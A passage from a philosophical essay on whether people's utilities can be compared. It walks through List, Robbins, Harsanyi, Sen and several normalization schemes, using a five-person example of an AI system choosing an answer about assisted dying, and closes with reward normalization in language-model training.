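The last way around the theorem is to collect more information. People could grade each answer, from "excellent" to "terrible", and the system could choose the one with the highest median grade. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It works only if people mean much the same by "excellent", and it wouldn't help the minority in the example, because if the three give identical grades, their grade is always the median and A wins.

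The von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in the example are also extra information, but they don't help on their own, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, the philosopher Christian List (2002) goes through the kinds of utility information a rule might use and notes which allow it to meet Arrow's conditions. To meet them, a rule that uses utilities like these must also compare people's levels of utility, their gains and losses, or which side of a common zero they are on. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning.

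## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Whether Arrow was right depends partly on what we are trying to compare. List distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- A comparison of levels says that one person is at least as well off in one situation as another person is in the same or a different one. An example is the claim that the three supporters of assisted dying would be better off with C than the two opponents would be with A.
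- A comparison of gains and losses says how large a change is for one person relative to a change for another. Someone might claim that replacing C with A would help each of the three twice as much as it would hurt each of the two.
- A zero-line comparison says which side of some point people are on, where the point means the same for everyone, such as the border between pleasure and pain.

One person can have a lower level of utility than another and also gain less utility from the same good. For example, someone with a chronic illness may be far worse off than a healthy neighbour and still get less out of a week at the seaside.

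### Which rule needs which comparison

List calls two sets of utility functions informationally equivalent if the differences between them carry no information. A comparison is meaningful only if it is true in all equivalent sets or in none. For example, 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. But if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

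The table gives the main cases from List's classification. The last column adds three rules, explained below, that can use the information.

| Changes that lose no information | Levels | Gains and losses | Zero line | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that keep each person's order, and they may differ between people | No | No | No | – |
| A new zero and unit for each person (VNM utility) | No | No | No | – |
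| A new unit for each person, with zeros fixed | No | No | Yes | Nash product |
| Any that keep the order, if everyone's numbers change in the same way | Yes | No | No | Maximin |
| A new zero for each person, and one new unit for all | No | Yes | No | Adding |
| One new zero and one new unit for all | Yes | Yes | No | Adding, maximin |

Adding up utilities requires a shared unit. In the five-person example, C wins with 3.1, against 3 for A, 2 for B and 1.2 for D. Multiplying the two opponents' numbers by 20 changes only their unit, so their preferences stay the same. For each of them, B, their favourite, goes from 1 to 20 and C from 0.95 to 19. But B now wins with 40, against 39.2 for C. Where each person's scale has its zero doesn't affect which option wins, because adding 100 to one person's numbers raises every option's total by 100.

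Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person is best off, so it requires comparing people's levels of utility. With the original numbers it picks C, which leaves nobody below 0.4. If we add 2 to each of the three supporters' numbers, the two opponents become the worst off under every option, and maximin picks B, whose worst-off person has 1, compared with 0.95 under C. If we add 2 to the opponents' numbers instead, it picks A. Neither change affects which option has the highest total. Squaring everybody's original numbers gives A the highest total instead, but maximin still picks C.

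The Nash product multiplies together each person's utility above that person's own zero. The zero is usually the disagreement point, which is what the person would get if the group reached no agreement. This rule doesn't require a shared unit. Multiplying the two opponents' numbers by 20 makes every option's product 400 times as large, so the ranking stays the same. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains that once each person has a fixed zero, we can compare ratios between people without a common unit. For example, a change that doubles one person's utility and halves another's leaves the product the same.

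But the choice of zeros can change the winner. If each person's zero is their least favourite answer, C wins, because A and B each give somebody a utility of zero, which makes the product zero. If the two opponents' zero is instead an outcome as far below A as A is below B, A wins with a product of 1 against about 0.24 for C. Someone still has to decide what happens if the five disagree. A designer could say that the system then declines to answer, which makes D the disagreement point. C wins again in that case, because it is the only answer that all five prefer to D.

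Baccelli also points out that VNM utilities allow one kind of comparison between people without further assumptions. C is 40 per cent of the way from worst to best for the three and 95 per cent for the two, and changing the zero or unit of a person's scale doesn't alter those percentages. But they don't show whether the difference between worst and best matters more to one person than to another. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that if utility means only preference satisfaction, we should treat everyone's range from worst to best as equal, a claim we discuss in the next section.

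### Jevons and Robbins

Multiplying the two opponents' utilities by 20 is a smaller version of a thought experiment by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons argued that people weigh motives only against others in their own mind, and that there is "a gulf" between one mind and another. One person might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if the difference applied equally to everything they felt, nobody could detect it. The fuller passage in Levy and Peart (2016) shows that Jevons didn't think economists needed to compare different people's feelings.

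Many economists compared different people's utilities, particularly when arguing for redistribution. The more money people have, the less they value an extra pound. These economists inferred that a rich person values it less than a poor person does, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected to inferring a comparison between two people from a claim about one. If we disagree about which of two things someone prefers, we can ask them or watch what they choose. If we disagree about whether a person with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction than another with £2,000, asking won't help, because each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction.

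Robbins admitted that people make such comparisons every day, but thought the comparisons rested on conventions that vary from place to place. Western democracies assume for some purposes that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction. Someone from another society might say that members of their caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call this claim hateful but couldn't show it was false. Robbins felt "unutterable fury" at being told, as a matter of science, that a neighbour had the same capacity for satisfaction. But Robbins was willing to assume equality for convenience, and accepted that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. An error theorist who wants to avoid instability can therefore assume equality too.

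Robbins later said, in 1938, that comparisons of utility between people were "more like judgments of value than judgments of verifiable fact" (quoted in Hammond 1991, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*). By then he also thought the dispute had few practical implications, since both sides agreed that economists should make such assumptions and explore what followed from them.

Robbins makes a good case that we have no direct test for comparing different people's satisfactions. To conclude that there is no fact to test, we would need a further premise, such as the logical positivists' view that a factual claim is meaningless if it can't be verified.

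### What the evidence leaves open

List separates these two points by drawing on the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who asked how we could translate an unknown language. Suppose a speaker says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". If we adjust our translations of the speaker's other words to match, either reading fits everything the speaker says and does.

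Evidence underdetermines a theory if it also fits a rival that contradicts the first. The choice between them is also indeterminate if no further fact makes one of them correct. Quine thought that evidence underdetermines theories in physics, but that there is still a fact about which theory is true. He thought there is no fact about which of two rival translations is correct.

To test whether evidence could settle comparisons of utility, List imagines that we have far better evidence than anyone does. If we knew everything each person would choose, including between gambles, we would still have only their VNM utilities. Perfect readings of facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity, or of how readily someone picks one option over another, wouldn't settle the comparison either. Two people might have identical readings because they feel the same, or because one feels everything ten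 times as strongly but shows only a tenth as much of it. To rule out the second possibility, we have to assume that the same readings indicate the same strength of feeling in everyone, and we can't establish that from the readings themselves.

So the evidence doesn't settle how one person's utility compares with another's. If no further fact settles it either, such comparisons are indeterminate. List argues that people can still make them, just as they can translate by relying on long-standing conventions. One way is to adopt a norm that certain situations, such as severe deprivation and having as much as one can use, count as equally bad or equally good for everybody. Two such situations, together with people's choices between gambles, fix a common zero and unit. Another way is to treat equal readings as signs of equal utility because that is the simplest assumption, without insisting that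 it is true.

List describes both methods as non-arbitrary. An error theorist can agree that they aren't groundless, since a designer may have a reason to adopt a norm the users already accept or an assumption that is simple to apply. But agreeing on a unit of utility is harder than agreeing on a translation. Whether "Gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" makes little difference to anyone who wants to talk about rabbits, whereas the choice of unit in the five-person example can change which option everyone gets. The two opponents have a motive to reject a convention under which C wins if another would give them B.

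### Three replies to the sceptic

The economist John Harsanyi replied that people are much alike. If two people have similar preferences and react in similar ways, it is, in a phrase List quotes, a "completely gratuitous hypothesis" to suppose that one secretly feels a thousand times more than the other. Scientists don't generally assume hidden differences without evidence.

Rossi (2006) raises two objections in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*. The first is that simplicity may be a good reason to use a theory, but it is doubtful evidence of what the world is like. The second is that assuming strengths of preference are comparable between people doesn't help to explain behaviour. If I order coffee because I like it much better than tea, you can explain my order without knowing whether I like coffee more than you do.

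Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, proposes a solution that would strengthen Harsanyi's reply. If each kind of evaluative attitude corresponds to a kind of brain state, then two people in the same brain state have the same attitude, and that state can help explain their behaviour. But Sevilla leaves open whether any single attitude measures how well someone's life is going overall. A sceptic could also ask how we know that the same brain state feels the same to two people. That doubt is hard to answer, but it applies to all knowledge of other minds, including the belief that other people feel pain.

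The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we already compare ourselves with others whenever we try to understand them. According to Gandjour's summary in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024), Davidson's reason was that we interpret people's behaviour by projecting some of our own beliefs and desires onto them. Gandjour notes that Weintraub disputed this argument in 1998. One problem is that interpretation may not give us a common unit for measuring the strength of different people's desires. I may have to assume that you, like me, want shelter in a storm more than you want an ice cream. But if all your desires were 20 times as strong, I would still expect you to go indoors.

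Williams thinks our ordinary comparisons are sound but agrees that it is puzzling what facts could make them true. He tries to supply those facts by adding an account of feelings to a theory of how we interpret one another. If feelings help determine how strong a desire is, it would be a mistake to multiply the strength of someone's desires by 20 without changing their feelings.

The third reply appeals to everyday life. Rossi quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which two children have to share a can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. They both recognize that Adam's preference is stronger, so they agree on the chowder. It would be odd to tell them that their comparison was meaningless.

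In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) points out that people also make similar comparisons within their own lives. They remember being happier after leaving a job, or save money because they expect to need it more later. Someone deciding whether to have therapy may be choosing between future selves with different personalities. Pivato thinks that if people can compare themselves with those selves, they can probably compare themselves with at least some other people.

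But memory connects me to my past self and not to you, so comparing my utility with my past self's is not quite like comparing it with yours. As Rossi says, the soup example shows only that people believe such comparisons. These beliefs might all be mistaken, a position Rossi calls an "error theory" about comparisons.

None of these replies proves that utilities are comparable, but Harsanyi's reply and the everyday examples make the thousandfold difference hard to believe. We have some reason to expect people with similar bodies and brains to have similar capacities for feeling, and no reason to think the two opponents of assisted dying have far greater ones. This supports rough comparisons, but not the claim that people's units of utility are exactly equal.

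### Why moral error theory doesn't settle the question

An error theory about comparisons of utility between people neither implies moral error theory nor follows from it. A moral error theorist can believe that a person with a broken leg is suffering more than one with a mild itch, because that claim is about what two people feel and doesn't imply that anyone ought to treat the leg first.

Someone who believes in moral facts can also doubt that we can compare people's utilities. Jevons had "no hesitation" in accepting the utilitarian theory that an action's effect on human happiness makes it right or wrong, but he maintained that we can't compare one mind with another. These views don't contradict each other, but they are awkward to hold together because they seem to leave us unable to tell whether many actions are right. A realist who bases morality on rights or promises might not need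 such comparisons.

As Scarantino explains in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Robbins distinguished comparisons of utility from judgments about what people ought to do. Robbins thought that even if science could show that a policy increased total satisfaction, whether anyone ought to adopt it would be a further question. His claim that comparisons are "essentially normative" can obscure this distinction.

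Scanlon (1991), in *The moral basis of interpersonal comparisons*, sees no general problem in comparing people's happiness or well-being, apart from extreme philosophical scepticism. He thinks the difficulty arises because economists and political philosophers want comparisons of well-being that don't depend on value judgments. If "better off" means having a life that is objectively more worthwhile, an error theorist about all values can't accept that anyone is better off than anyone else. But they can still compare how strongly people feel or want something, which are the comparisons a designer needs to serve people's preferences.

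### Partial comparability

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that economists had considered only full comparability and none at all, though many ordinary judgments require something in between. In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of the emperor Nero. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to measure everyone's utility on an exact common scale. Suppose there were a million of them and each lost as much, on their own scale, as Nero gained on his. Nero's gain would outweigh their losses only if a unit on his scale were worth more than a million times the average unit on theirs, which is far more than Jevons's thousandfold difference.

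As Pivato describes it, Sen proposed adding up people's utilities using a range of possible sets of weights instead of a single set. One option ranks above another if its total is higher under every set of weights in the range. If which option has the higher total depends on the weights, the two remain unranked.

In the five-person example, give each of the three supporters a weight of 1 and each of the two opponents a weight *w*. The totals are 3 for A, 2*w* for B, 1.2 + 1.9*w* for C and 0.6 + 0.6*w* for D. The winner depends on *w*:

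| Weight on each of the two opponents | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.95 | A |
| Between about 0.95 and 12 | C |
| Above 12 | B |

If the designer allows every positive weight, the result is the Pareto ranking, which settles only C over D, the one pair on which all five people agree. A single exact weight settles every pair. Now suppose the designer is confident only that *w* is between a half and 2. Then C ranks above B, and D ranks below the other three, but A remains unranked against both B and C. This range settles four of the six pairs instead of one, and reduces the choice to A or C.

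Sen also pointed out that limited comparisons are often enough to make a decision. If the designer thought that *w* was between 1 and 10, C would beat every other answer, even though some of the others would remain unranked against each other.

The designer still has to justify the range, and a sceptic as strict as Jevons would accept no limits on it. But even very wide limits would exclude B, which wins only if the difference between the best and worst answers matters more than 12 times as much to each opponent as to each supporter. The designer might reasonably rule that out after talking to all five. Choosing between A and C is much harder, because it depends on whether the difference matters at least 95 per cent as much to the opponents as to the supporters. Comparing Nero with the other Romans, or Adam with Eve, requires far less precision.

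## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

With B and D eliminated, C wins if *w*, the weight on each opponent of assisted dying relative to each supporter, is above 0.947, and A wins if it is below. A normalization scheme calculates *w* from people's existing utilities, so it doesn't have to be measured. The scheme rescales each person's utilities so that some feature, such as the gap between the highest and lowest, is the same size for everyone.

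### Six schemes and two winners

Each scheme divides a person's utilities by a number, *s*, and then adds up the results across people. In the table, u(x) is a person's utility for option x, and the maximum, minimum and mean are taken over that person's utilities for the four answers. A larger *s* gives a person less influence, so *w* is a supporter's *s* divided by an opponent's.

| Scheme | *s* | Each supporter | Each opponent | *w* | Winner |
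|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (zero-one) | maximum − minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | C |
| Mean to maximum | maximum − mean | 0.6 | 0.4375 | 1.37 | C |
| Minimum to mean | mean − minimum | 0.4 | 0.5625 | 0.71 | A |
| Variance | √(average of (u(x) − mean)²) | 0.374 | 0.426 | 0.88 | A |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between u(x) and u(y), over all pairs | 0.533 | 0.608 | 0.88 | A |
| One dollar | utility of one extra dollar | ? | ? | ? | ? |

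Range normalization doesn't change the original numbers, so C wins by 3.1 to 3. Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance. The supporters' utilities are 1, 0, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.36, 0.16, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.14, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.14, or 0.374. The same steps give 0.426 for the opponents. After the division, A is worth 2.67 to each supporter and 0 to each opponent, for a total of 8.02. C is worth 1.07 to each supporter and 2.23 to each opponent, for a total of 7.66, so A wins.

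Most of these schemes appear in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020), which attributes the minimum-to-mean scheme to Sen and the mean-to-maximum scheme to the philosopher Andrew Sepielli. Sen described his as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities sum to 1. Both men wanted to show that range normalization had alternatives that were just as justified, not to recommend one. Sepielli said that picking range normalization "seems arbitrary".

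The last row needs information about money. Suppose each supporter would pay $50 to replace B with A, each opponent would pay $200 to replace A with B, and these sums are small enough that every dollar in them matters equally to the person paying. Then *w* is 4, and C wins with a total value of $440, against $400 for B and $150 for A. If we swap the two sums, *w* is a quarter and A wins. But whichever group offers more might do so because its members care more or because they are richer, and we can't tell which from the sums. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) call it "highly implausible" that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good regardless of wealth.

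A designer could use the dollar as a convention without believing that. One commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about these schemes, favoured the dollar because range normalization can depend on extreme outcomes that will never happen. But the commenter also noted that if someone hardly cares about money, the scheme divides their utilities by a number near zero and gives them enormous weight. Using a broad basket of resources instead of dollars would reduce this problem.

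### Is range normalization the only scheme for someone who cares about preferences?

Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility merely represents preference, as textbooks say, then everyone's highest utility must be equal, and so must everyone's lowest. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo 2026), a post named after Hausman's paper, gives an AI-written summary of the argument, and Hausman called the summary accurate. Taken literally, the textbook statement means that a person's utility is only their position in their own ranking. Two people at the bottom of their rankings have none of their preferences satisfied, so neither can be lower than the other. Two people at the top have everything they want, and to say that one is higher we would need some other idea of how well off they are, such as how happy they feel. The argument doesn't appeal to fairness, but it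 does require preferences to have a top and a bottom.

Hausman thought the results were ethically unacceptable because someone with modest wants would count as better off than someone with grand ones who had the same things. He concluded that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences. An error theorist doesn't have to accept that conclusion, because the person in our problem wants to satisfy preferences and doesn't need a theory about what makes a life go well.

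Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, replied that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. Weintraub also used Hausman's demand for ethically acceptable comparisons against him, arguing that if a conception of well-being has to meet it, other plausible conceptions face problems too.

I think Weintraub is right about the rule, for a reason given in the previous section. If preferences contain no information about whether one person's top is higher than another's, it doesn't follow that the tops are equal, because there may be no fact about how they compare. Hausman could answer that preference satisfaction is a proportion, like the fullness of a glass, and that two full glasses are equally full. That seems correct, but a designer who adds up proportions treats a tenth of one glass as worth a tenth of another, and glasses come in different sizes.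 Hausman did point out that adding proportions sometimes makes sense, as when we rank environments by the percentage of their maximum height that people reach, which shows that we can add them if we want to.

Sevilla points out a problem for anyone who does think the zero-one rule measures well-being. If we could read minds, we might find that one person was depressed with his best choice while another was happy with hers. The rule would still count them as equally well off, so the depression would have to be irrelevant. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, thinks we can avoid this problem by distinguishing preferences from desires.

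Hausman's rule also differs from the first row of the table. His scale runs from the best to the worst of everything a person has conceived of, and he explicitly rejected setting 0 and 1 at the worst and best options on offer. Suppose the gap between A and B is a thousandth of each supporter's full scale and half a thousandth of each opponent's. Then *w* is a half, and Hausman's rule picks A. Oddly, the rule also gives less influence to people with vivid imaginations, because their scales include more bliss and more misery, so the differences between real options take up less of the scale.

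### Axioms for range normalization

Economists call adding up range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive it from a condition about conflicts between two people. If one person prefers gamble p to gamble q, another prefers q to p just as strongly, and everyone else is indifferent, the social ordering must rank p and q as tied.

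Karni and Weymark measure strength in probabilities. A preference for p over q has a strength of 0.3 if moving from q to p is worth as much to the person as a 30-percentage-point rise in their chance of getting their favourite outcome instead of their least favourite. Harsanyi's theorem, which the next section explains, shows that under Karni and Weymark's other conditions the social ordering comes from a weighted sum of utilities. If one person gains 0.3 and another loses 0.3, a tie requires 0.3 times the first weight to equal 0.3 times the second, so the weights are equal.

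The range enters this argument through the measure of strength, and Karni and Weymark say that using that measure is a normative judgment. They accept that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ. They offer several defences of it, including its simplicity, but call them all contentious. If we measured strength in standard deviations instead, the same proof would give variance normalization.

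The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the five-person example either. For each person, it requires a pair of gambles where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. This takes more options than people, and it is impossible when three people have identical preferences.

Other derivations don't assume a measure of strength at the start. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened Arrow's conditions and found that relative utilitarianism was the only rule that met the weaker set. They argued that basing comparisons between people on preferences requires dropping IIA. To find out how strongly someone prefers A to C, we have to look at how they rank both against other options, which IIA doesn't allow.

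Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, simplify this approach. They imagine watching a planner who chooses for a group, and ask at what rate the planner trades one person's chance of their favourite outcome, rather than their least favourite, against another person's. Three axioms govern this exchange rate:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. The planner can't give someone extra weight for having unusual tastes compared with everybody else.
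- Invariance: the rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone regards it as equivalent to some gamble over the others. Once separability holds, this stops the planner from giving someone less weight for having bad taste.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everybody alike.

Together these fix the rate at one to one, which is range normalization. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so the designer in our example would need at least 31 answers.

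Börgers and Choo say they don't need the axioms to be plausible as norms, because they are describing what a planner's choices would reveal. An error theorist can accept their theorem on those terms. But a designer who hasn't chosen a rule yet still needs a reason to want a planner who satisfies the axioms. Anonymity is easy to want if the aim is to serve everybody. The case for invariance is less obvious, though it has a practical appeal when people start adding options to the list.

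### Equal say and the case for variance

MacAskill and colleagues judge the schemes by what they call the principle of equal say, which is that each party should have the same influence over decisions. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to weigh theories against each other, much as a designer has to weigh different people's preferences.

In one of their cases, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalization makes the two scales equally long, so a single lie counts as much on the absolutist scale as condemning ten billion people to agony does on the utilitarian one. The danger to one family is tiny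 by comparison, so range normalization implies that Sophie shouldn't lie. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this would be true even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 per cent.

Suppose one user cares only that the system never swears, while another cares about a thousand things, from lethal medical advice to typing errors. If we scale their utilities to have the same range over everything the system might do, one swear word counts as much for the first user as lethal advice does for the second.

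Variance normalization reduces this effect because it uses all of a person's utilities, not only the extremes. Suppose two users rate 100 options. The first gives half of them 0 and half 1, for a standard deviation of 0.5. The second gives one option 0, one option 1 and the other 98 a half, for a standard deviation of about 0.07. Equalizing the standard deviations makes the second user's scale about seven times as long as the first's. The opponents of assisted dying are a mild case of the first type. Variance normalization gives each of them a weight of only 0.88 because they have two answers near the top and two well below, while three of the supporters' four numbers are close together at the lower end.

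MacAskill and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. In one, they treat a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. If someone is indifferent between all the options, their point lies on the diagonal line where every coordinate is equal, and they have no influence on the result. So we could measure a person's influence by how far their point is from that line. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so if we use it, giving everyone equal influence requires variance normalization.

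But distance can be measured in other ways. If we add up the differences along each coordinate, equal say means equalizing the average distance from the median. In the five-person example this gives a *w* of 0.73, and A wins. If we count only the largest difference along any coordinate, we get range normalization, and C wins. MacAskill and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right kind.

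The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how the weight is divided among the parties, and we give one of them slightly more. If equal say means that the extra weight is equally likely to change the decision whoever gets it, the result is mean absolute difference normalization. If we also count how much the party gains when the decision changes, measured on the normalized scale, the result is variance normalization. The paper argues for the second version because people care how much they win as well as how often. Variance is the only scheme that both arguments can support, and the paper concludes that it is the best of the statistical schemes.

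That is a reasonable case for variance if we want equal say. It also shows how ambiguous "equal say" is, because supporters of assisted dying could ask for it under one measure and get A, while opponents could ask for it under another and get C.

### Copies of an option

Armstrong worked on these schemes with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and the work raised his opinion of range normalization, which he calls the "dumbest" of them. One reason is how it handles clones, which are copies of an option that everybody values exactly as much as the original.

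Suppose somebody adds two reworded versions of A to the list. Nobody's best or worst utility changes, so range normalization still picks C by 3.1 to 3. But three of the six options are now worth 1 to each supporter and 0 to each opponent. The supporters' standard deviation rises from 0.374 to 0.416, while the opponents' rises only from 0.426 to 0.438. That raises *w* to 0.951, just over the threshold, so adding the copies makes A lose to C, by 7.21 to 7.22.

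Armstrong shows that clones can change the scale under all the other statistical schemes too. The invariance axiom is attractive in practice because it rules this out, since a clone is the simplest kind of redundant option. A designer who lets users or a language model suggest answers has good reason to want a scheme that ignores duplicates. The designer could instead remove the duplicates, or give every answer a probability and split it among the copies, but either way somebody would have to decide when two answers are the same.

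Armstrong's other worry is about irrelevant information. Suppose the system learns the result of a coin toss before it makes some decision, and nobody cares about the coin. It now has more policies available, since it could do one thing after heads and another after tails. If we average over all these policies, the variance that comes from that decision falls by half. The utilities of people who care mainly about that decision then have a smaller standard deviation, so those people gain weight relative to everyone else. Range normalization doesn't change, because the best policy is still to do the best thing whichever way the coin lands.

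No scheme of this kind protects against lying. If one supporter claims to find C as bad as B, C's total under range normalization falls from 3.1 to 2.7, and A wins. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt found variance normalization resistant to such lies in some circumstances where the liar doesn't know the others' utilities.

### One decision or all of them

So far we have scaled the utilities using only the four answers to one question. MacAskill and colleagues call this narrow normalization. Broad normalization uses one scale for each person across every decision the system might face.

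Narrow normalization has a simple defect. When there are only two options, each person has a preferred one and a less preferred one, and every narrow statistical scheme sets the gap between them to the same size. Adding up the results is then just majority voting, with all its cycles. The proof in the paper translates easily into ten people:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Z, Y, X |
| 3 | X, Z, Y |
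| 3 | Y, X, Z |

Given two options at a time, the system picks Y over X by seven to three, Z over Y by seven to three, and X over Z by six to four, so its choices form a cycle. A related problem arises in the five-person example, where range normalization picks C from the four answers, but A wins by 3 to 2.75 if we remove B and rescale.

Broad normalization avoids this because the scale stays fixed when the list of options changes. It also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. Suppose the opponents of assisted dying care three times as much about some other question the system handles, while the supporters care about no other question more than this one. Broad range normalization then sets *w* to a third, and A wins.

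The broad version is much harder to use. The designer has to know roughly where each answer falls among all the things each person might get from the system. To normalize by variance, the designer also needs a probability for every decision that might come up. MacAskill and colleagues still recommend the broad version because they are looking for a criterion of what is right, not a practical method. That reason doesn't help a designer who has to program something, and an error theorist doesn't think there is a criterion to find. In practice the designer would probably estimate the scale from a sample of real questions. Someone would have to choose that sample, and a group whose main concerns were left out would get too much weight on the remaining questions.

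### Is equal say a moral premise?

The answer depends on what the scheme is for. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three possible aims:

- To find the true comparison. People's ranges, or their variances, really are equal, and the scheme reports this.
- To be fair. Some people really do have stronger preferences than others, but we shouldn't let them dominate. The usual example is the "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that adding up true utilities would give it everything.
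- To make a common scale where there isn't one. No fact settles how two people's utilities compare, and we need some scale in order to reach an agreement.

If we want the true comparison, equal say seems like the wrong kind of consideration, because wanting people to have equal influence is no evidence that they feel things equally strongly. (MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about this.) The available evidence, which is the similarity of human brains and bodies, gives some support to the idea that people's full ranges of utility are alike, but none to the idea that two people care equally about the gap between the best and worst answers to a question about assisted dying.

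If we justify equal say by fairness, it is a moral premise, at least when we present it as something the designer owes the users. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Our problem involves people, so equal say is more natural here than in their problem about theories, and its moral content is also plainer. An error theorist has to deny that the designer owes anyone an equal say.

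The third aim is the one an error theorist can easily adopt. A designer who wants the five to accept the result can offer them a scale that doesn't obviously favour anybody. This is one way of understanding range voting, in which voters score each candidate between fixed limits and the highest total wins. The designer then wants equal say, or expects the users to want it, and so has a reason to avoid the dollar scheme if some users are much richer than others. Equal say also rules out the minimum-to-mean and mean-to-maximum scales for anyone who thinks that turning a person's utilities upside down shouldn't change their influence. That leaves range, variance and similar methods, which give different results for A and C.

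The designer could choose between range and variance normalization by considering which problems are likely to arise. If users can add answers to the list, clones are a serious problem and range normalization is safer. If some users care about only one thing, range normalization lets them dominate, so variance normalization is better. A designer who faces neither problem, or both, may have no reason to prefer either method.

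### Scaling rewards in AI training

Developers face the same problem when they train a model on several goals at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Rewards for correctness, brevity and politeness have no natural common unit, so developers have to choose one before adding them.

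Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This is narrow variance normalization with prompts in place of people. Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. If five out of ten responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each correct response gets a training signal of 1. If only one in ten is correct, the standard deviation is 0.3 and that response gets a signal of 3. Without the division, the signals would be 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

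Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treated this extra weight as a bias and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also stopped dividing by the length of the response, which had encouraged long wrong answers. The model reasoned about as well as before and wrote shorter responses. Because they made both changes together, the shorter responses are weak evidence about the effect of the standard deviation, and the length term is the more likely cause.

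When a model is trained on several rewards, it matters whether they are normalized before or after they are added. Suppose the model writes two responses, and one is better on correctness but equal on format. Their total rewards might be 1 and 0. If that response is better on both, the totals are 2 and 0. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average from each total and divides by the standard deviation. This gives 1 and −1 in both cases, so the model gets no extra credit for improving on both. In *GDPO*, Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues (2026) normalize each reward separately before adding them, which gives 1 and −1 in the first case and 2 and −2 in the second. They found that this worked better than ordinary GRPO in training models to use software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code.

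A designer could apply either method to the five people by training a reward model on each person and treating the four answers as a group. If the rewards run from 0 to 1 and the designer adds them before normalizing, C ranks first, since dividing every total by the same number can't change their order. If the designer normalizes each person's rewards first, A ranks first by 2.17 to 1.82. (These totals are lower than the earlier ones because the method also subtracts each person's average, which doesn't change the order.) But the language model writes the responses in the group, including any clones. If three of six responses amount to A and the others are B, C and D, normalizing first puts C ahead.

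## Harsanyi's theorem: from unanimity to a weighted sum

Every normalization scheme adds up people's scaled utilities, but a designer could instead multiply them or look only at the lowest. The best-known argument for adding is in Harsanyi's (1955) *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain, Arrow's theorem is most naturally about options whose outcomes are certain, whereas Harsanyi built on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of gambles. Arrow found that no rule met his conditions, but Harsanyi's lead to a weighted sum of people's utilities.

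### The theorem

The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy expected utility theory.
- The social ordering also ranks gambles, and it satisfies expected utility theory too.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the social ordering ranks them as equal.

Choose any VNM utility functions u₁ to uₙ for the people, and any VNM utility function U for the social ordering. The theorem is that there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every gamble,

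U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

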